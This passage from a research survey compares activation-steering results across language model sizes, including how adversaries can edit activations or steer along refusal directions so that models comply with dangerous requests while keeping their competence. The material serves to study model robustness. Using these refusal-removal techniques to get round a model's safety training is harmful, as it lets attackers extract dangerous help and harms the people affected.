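With 16 bits per coordinate and Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the limit for a width of 2,048 is about 2,100 tokens. Fort's attacks reached 6 per cent of it. The formula doesn't guarantee that attacks will reach the same share of the limit in every model, but across the Pythia models the share stayed between 4 and 7 per cent.

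Attackers who can only choose words have much less control than those who can edit activations. In Pythia 70M, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, whereas editing one token's activation could dictate 24. Most of this gap arises because a token offers fewer possible choices than an activation. Per bit of input, replacing tokens was 2.6 times as effective as editing activations.

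Fort's measure does not show whether wider models are easier to steer away from refusal. To dictate a random sequence, an attacker must select one outcome from an enormous number, whereas changing a refusal to compliance means selecting one of two. Even in the narrowest model, an attacker could dictate 24 tokens, or about 380 bits of control. The number of coordinates is therefore unlikely to limit an attacker who wants to change one behaviour, at any of the widths tested.

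Fort also set no limit on the size of the added vector, and lists size-limited changes as future work. The theorems about adversarial examples and the superposition account both concern small changes, so Fort's results can't show which is right. A wide model might let an attacker dictate a long text, yet still need as large a relative push as a narrow model before it stops refusing.

### When random directions work

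In 2025, researchers reported that steering a model along even a random direction sometimes weakens its refusals. A count of "attack directions" is therefore almost meaningless on its own, because there are unlimited random directions and some fraction of them will pass a weak enough test.

Counting only perpendicular directions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1 per cent of random directions pass the test at every width. A randomly chosen full set of perpendicular directions would contain about 15 that pass at a width of 1,536 and 51 at 5,120. The count would more than triple, but an attacker who tried one random direction would have the same 1 per cent chance of finding one that passes in either model.

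A random direction can pass because the push is very large. If refusal depends on one linear readout, the 1 per cent of random directions most closely aligned with it have a cosine of at least about 2.33/√d with it, where d is the model's width. At a width of 1,536, a push that works along all of those directions, but few others, must be about 17 times as large as the smallest push that works along the readout itself. At a width of 5,120, it must be about 31 times as large. A push that large may also disrupt the model in other ways, and a test that checks only for missing refusals could count the damage as a successful attack.

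The effect of random directions also varies between models. In Winninger's experiments, removing them raised compliance in the smallest Qwen3 model but not in the two largest. To compare the number of directions across widths, researchers therefore have to use the same relative strength, check that the model still answers harmless requests normally, and count only directions that clearly outperform random ones in the same model.

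## Are larger models easier or harder to steer?

Some researchers have found that larger models respond less to steering, while others have found that they respond more or about the same. The results differ partly because each group measured steering strength differently.

Many of these studies use contrastive activation addition, a method that Rimsky and colleagues developed. It starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the answer at the end. Both texts in a pair might contain the same question with two options, A and B, after which one text gives the letter for the behaviour of interest and the other gives the opposite letter. Researchers record the activation at the last token of each text, in one layer, and subtract. The texts are otherwise identical, so the subtraction cancels most of what the activations encode about the topic. Averaging over n pairs gives the steering vector:

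v = (1/n) × the sum of (x⁺ − x⁻) over all pairs

Here x⁺ is the activation for the text that shows the behaviour, and x⁻ is the activation for the other text. Steering adds mv to the activation, where m is a positive or negative coefficient. Since v is not a unit vector, the push has length |m| |v|, so the same coefficient can give a push of a different length in each model and layer.

### A decline across Llama 2

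Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested activation steering on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Each test question contained a dangerous request and two possible replies, one refusing and one complying. They added or subtracted a refusal vector at each layer in turn and measured the change in how often each model chose the refusal. They did not vary the strength of the push, and gave each vector the average length of the difference vectors in their data.

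Steering worked best about 40 per cent of the way through the layers. Pushing away from refusal had a larger effect than pushing towards it in all three models, perhaps because safety training had left little room for more refusal. The largest effect shrank with model size, and Ali and colleagues fitted it with the curve

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 exp(−0.42P)

where P is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest.

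Three models are too few to establish an exponential curve with a floor of 0.081. The curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and then level off. Testing its shape or its floor would require at least one more model.

The results are also weak evidence about the effect of width, which only doubles across the three models, from 4,096 to 8,192, while the parameter count grows tenfold. The fitted effect falls by more than half between the two smaller models, where width rises by 25 per cent, but by only about a tenth between the two larger ones, where width rises by 60 per cent.

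Ali and colleagues suggest that steering has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it. But depth, like width, fits the decline in steering's effect poorly. With steering at 40 per cent of the depth, about 19 layers follow in the smallest model, 24 in the middle one and 48 in the largest, so the big increase comes between the middle and largest models, after most of the decline.

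### The same peak at a larger coefficient

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which also have widths of 4,096 and 8,192. This time the researchers varied the coefficient, from −10 to 10. The published curves average over behaviours that include honesty, power-seeking, corrigibility and several personality traits.

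Steering increased the behaviour at coefficients up to about 2 in the smaller model and up to about 6 in the larger one. Both models reached the same peak effect, and both began to produce gibberish at still higher coefficients. Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller one's.

They conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better, but their evidence is mixed. An unsteered Llama 3 70B graded the steered models' answers to new questions, and the smaller model's coherence fell much faster as the coefficient rose. But the larger model did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. With a coefficient of 2 and vectors built from 89 examples, its score fell by 8.4 per cent, while the smaller model's rose by 3.7 per cent. The larger model also did worse with every other number of examples they tried.

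Steering had no obvious effect on the behaviour in either model for the new questions, which differed in style from the ones used to build the vectors. The equal peaks therefore apply only to questions like those in the original dataset.

### Could unequal activations explain the disagreement?

Suppose two models respond identically to pushes of the same relative strength, but a given coefficient produces only a third as much relative strength in the larger model. An experimenter who varies the coefficient will find the same peak in both models, but at three times the coefficient in the larger one, while an experimenter who fixes the coefficient at a modest value will find that the larger model responds less.

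Two studies disagree on whether larger models are harder to steer, and their disagreement matches a difference in what they held fixed. Ali and colleagues kept one push length per layer and found that steering became less effective as models grew, while Hao and colleagues varied the coefficient and found the same peak effect across model sizes.

Width alone would not create a threefold difference. If activation coordinates keep the same typical size, doubling the width makes the activation only 1.4 times as long. The rest would have to come from the length of the steering vector or from differences in training.

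Two results don't fit the explanation well. If a coefficient of 2 were a relatively weaker push in the larger Llama 3 model, it should have lowered the MMLU score less than in the smaller one, but it lowered it more. Projecting out the refusal direction involves no coefficient, yet when Arditi and colleagues did this in Llama 2, it worked less well in the two larger models than in the smallest. Qwen models showed no such drop. The Llama 2 drop comes in the same place as the one in Ali and colleagues' curve, so some of the decline may reflect how Meta trained those models.

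Unequal activations could therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different model generations and different behaviours. Repeating the Llama 2 experiment at several relative steering strengths would help separate these causes.

### Steering at matched relative strength

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines relative strength for contrastive activation addition as

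ρ = |m| |v| / (average length of unsteered activations at that layer)

If v has a length of 5 and activations have an average length of 50, a coefficient of 2 gives a relative strength of 0.2. In a model whose activations are three times as long, the same vector and coefficient give 0.07.

Activation sizes can differ greatly between models. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that typical feature activations in Gemma 3 1B were about 160 times as large as in GPT-2 or Pythia, so a steering strength that worked in the older models could have no effect in Gemma. Setting the strength in proportion to each model's activations achieved 93 to 99 per cent of the best result from a search over many strengths.

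Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested whether scale could create a false trend. They built steering vectors for 24 concepts, such as Paris and freedom, in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first measured steering using common shortcuts: an unscaled vector, one fixed coefficient, one fixed layer, and a score based on the probability of a single token. With these shortcuts, the measured effect rose steadily with model size.

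The push differed between models, however, because the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore set the push as a fraction of the activation's length, and used some of the concepts to choose the best layer and fraction for each model. On the remaining concepts, they measured how much steering favoured words for the target over words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo when the target was Paris.

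From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, in units of log-probability. The effect rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of model size (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Correcting any one of the shortcuts on its own removed the significant trend, so unequal units were not its only cause.

That interval makes the result look more precise than it is, because it accounts only for the choice of concepts. The effect also varies widely between models, and is strongest in the second smallest and weakest in the third smallest. An ordinary regression on the five averages gives a standard error of about 1.25 per doubling, so a sizeable trend in either direction is still possible. Wu, Zhao and Chen likewise present the result as a failure to detect a trend, not as proof that size is irrelevant.

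They also steered larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, and found clear effects in all of them. The effect in Qwen3 32B was 4.9, well below the 13.1 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Both models have a width of 5,120, so width can't explain the difference. The search over layers and strengths was coarser for the larger models, which may account for some of the gap.

Matching relative strength makes comparisons fairer but doesn't guarantee an equal dose. An activation may contain a large component that doesn't influence the behaviour. This component makes the activation longer, so a push of the same relative strength is larger compared with the part that does influence the behaviour.

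### How far can a push go before it does damage?

An attacker usually wants a model that complies and still gives competent answers. Raj measures the trade-off between compliance and competence with a behaviour–capability frontier, which shows the largest change in behaviour possible for a given loss of ability.

For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering worked best. Raj then found the coefficient that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on any of three tests (general knowledge, science and common sense) by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The pessimistic end of each confidence interval had to stay within that limit. Finally, Raj checked the chosen layer and coefficient, unchanged, on new questions.

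The experiment steered seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in both directions in four models, for a total of 56 cases. The table shows how many cases had a usable coefficient, and how many of those still changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions.

| Budget (percentage points) | Cases with a usable coefficient | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 |
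| 3 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 | 56 | 43 |

The changes in behaviour nearly always held up, so most failures came from lost ability. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect on behaviour.

The frontier limits losses only in the abilities it includes. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on mathematical word problems, which Raj had left out of the selection, fell by an average of 10 points. Multiple-choice results also carried over unevenly to free text. On a 0-to-4 scale, pushing away from refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but pushing towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51.

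These results can't show a trend with size, because all four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They do show how much models of the same width can differ. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have a width of 4,096, but with the 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five usable coefficients passed on new questions and none of Llama 2's three did. Although these numbers are small, width can't explain the difference.

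Raj also tested whether the cosine between two steering vectors predicts how much pushing along one changes the other's behaviour. At a relative strength of 0.2, the cosine weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease (correlation 0.29), but its absolute size barely predicted the size of the change (correlation 0.04). Near-orthogonality at the edited layer is therefore a poor guarantee against side effects, at least among these seven behaviours.

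Prompting a model to behave differently is also an alternative to steering it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares several steering methods with prompting on two models. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The advantage of steering was that its strength could be adjusted to produce very strong effects, though with more side effects.

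### Other comparisons across sizes

The clearest increase in steerability with size comes from a test of tool choice. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered which of 15 software tools, such as a calendar or a currency converter, a model would call. They averaged the last-layer activations on example requests for each tool, then moved the model's activations 70 per cent of the way from one tool's average to another's. The steering strength is therefore proportional to the gap between the two averages in each model, which adjusts for differences in activation scale between models.

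The push changed which tool the model called for 31 per cent of tool pairs in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 56 per cent at 4 billion, 73 per cent at 12 billion and 78 per cent at 27 billion. Qwen3 models showed a similar rise. The rate levels off near 78 per cent because at most 165 of the 210 pairs could switch in this test. Four of the tool names begin with the same token, and a single push at the last layer can change only the first token of the reply.

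The rise was less consistent on tools from real services. For a set of airline tools, the Gemma success rates were 60, 57, 70 and 47 per cent. Wu, Wang and colleagues also found that steering at the last layer worked much like directly raising the score of the target tool's name. The result may therefore reflect how models produce a word more than how they make a decision such as whether to refuse.

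In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered five Pythia models with simple concepts, such as Europe versus Asia. The average increase in the target word's probability was 0.011 in the smallest model, 0.038 in the second smallest and 0.037 in the largest, so most of the rise happened between the two smallest models.

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares steering in OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It scores the steered text on whether it shows the intended property, whether it is coherent and how varied it is. Across 16 combinations of dataset and steering method, the smaller model did significantly better in eight and the larger one in two.

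A larger model may also correct itself while it is being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards irrelevant topics as they answered ordinary questions. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better answer while the steering continued. This happened in 3.8 per cent of its answers and under 1 per cent of the four smaller models' answers.

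McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength for each direction until the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100, so unequal units of strength probably don't explain the difference. They can't tell whether size, architecture or training caused it. They also steered the largest model at an earlier relative depth than the others, which left more layers after that point to respond. Steering still succeeded in the great majority of answers.

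Some steering methods fail with no obvious pattern. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used vectors meant to make a model perform a task, such as translation, without worked examples in the prompt. Results varied greatly across model families and sizes, and many models showed little or no benefit even after the researchers searched for the best layer.

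Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors for Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but their results don't isolate the effect of size. The two larger models come from a later generation than the two smaller ones, and the researchers tested them on a smaller set of concepts.

The next table brings together the comparisons that allow some statement about size.

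| Source | Models | Width d | How the strength was set | Outcome, smallest model first | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 4,096–8,192 | One length per layer, not scaled to activations | Fitted peak effect: 0.21, 0.09, 0.08 | Down |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 4,096 and 8,192 | Range of coefficients, not scaled to activations | Same peak; useful up to 2 and up to 6 | Flat peak, larger coefficient |
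| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 1,024–5,120 | Fixed coefficient, not scaled to activations | Steady rise | Up |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | Same | Same | Fraction of activation length, chosen for each model | 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2, 13.1 | None detected |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 1,152–5,376 | 70% of the gap between tools | 31%, 56%, 73%, 78% | Up to the test's limit |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 1,024–5,120 | Same | 45%, 69%, 71%, 77%, 78% | Up to the test's limit |
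| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 768–4,096 | Full difference vector, not scaled to activations | 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030, 0.037 | Uneven |
| *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* | OLMo, 7B and 32B | 4,096 and 5,120 | Several strengths | Smaller model better in 8 of 16 cases, larger in 2 | Down |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Gemma 2 and Llama 3, 2B to 70B | 2,304–8,192 | Adjusted to an equal effect on first attempts | Self-correction under 1% in four models, 3.8% in the largest | More resistance in one model |

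None of these comparisons varies width alone. Across the same five sizes of Qwen3 models, the trend rises with model size for tool names, but there is no detectable trend for concepts. The tool test used versions trained to follow instructions and the concept test used base versions, so the difference may come from that training rather than from what the researchers steered.

The effect of steering often varies more between behaviours than between model sizes. In Qwen3 8B, Wu, Zhao and Chen measured an average effect of 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa raised the probability of the target word by 0.198 for continents but only 0.006 for odd and even numbers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and others moved in the wrong direction.

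Two measurements help predict which behaviours will respond to steering. Billa applied the model's output matrix to activations in earlier layers and checked whether the right answer ranked first. Concepts that passed this check more often were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 36 datasets and finds that steering works best when the individual differences, x⁺ − x⁻, point in similar directions. Neither measurement depends on how many other directions the space could hold.

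### How much of the width does a refusal vector need?

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested how much of a refusal vector they could discard. They estimated how strongly each coordinate contributed to the change in behaviour and set the least useful ones to zero. Steering kept most of its effect after they had removed about 85 per cent of the coordinates in Gemma 2 2B (leaving roughly 350), 88 per cent in Qwen3 8B (leaving roughly 490) and 96 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B (leaving roughly 120). In one case, they kept only nine of Llama's 3,072 coordinates, and the success rate on one set of harmful requests fell by about 5 per cent.

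The result means that the later layers respond mainly to a small part of what the original vector changes. It doesn't mean that the rest of the width is free for hundreds of other refusal directions, because a vector with nine nonzero coordinates is still a single direction, just as one with 3,072 is.

The extreme case is surprising because nothing in the architecture gives individual coordinates of the residual stream a special role. If the effect were spread over the 3,072 coordinates as in a random direction, the nine most important would carry only about 3 per cent of it. Training seems to have concentrated this model's refusal behaviour in a few coordinates.

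Cheng and colleagues also removed coordinates at random, and steering still worked with about 40 per cent of them gone. They interpret this as a sign that many coordinates carry the refusal signal redundantly. A simpler possibility is that the behaviour depends on one linear readout. Randomly removing 40 per cent of the coordinates would then leave about 60 per cent of the push along that readout, which may have been enough to change the behaviour.

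Steering only a few coordinates can also work better than steering all of them. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the 128-coordinate output of one attention component in Llama 2 7B to improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5 per cent without steering, 73.7 per cent when they steered the whole component and 74.5 per cent with the best single coordinate. They found that coordinate by trying many, so some of its small advantage may be luck. Across several tasks, their full method changed at most 100 coordinates and outperformed methods that changed hundreds or thousands.

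Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues bears more directly on the number of separate directions. They built refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways, one by subtracting averages and two by training. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, so someone counting directions by cosine might treat them as largely distinct. Yet the vectors worked through nearly the same connections inside each model, overlapping by about 90 per cent or more. The connections identified for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. An attacker could therefore find several dissimilar vectors this way and still be using one mechanism.
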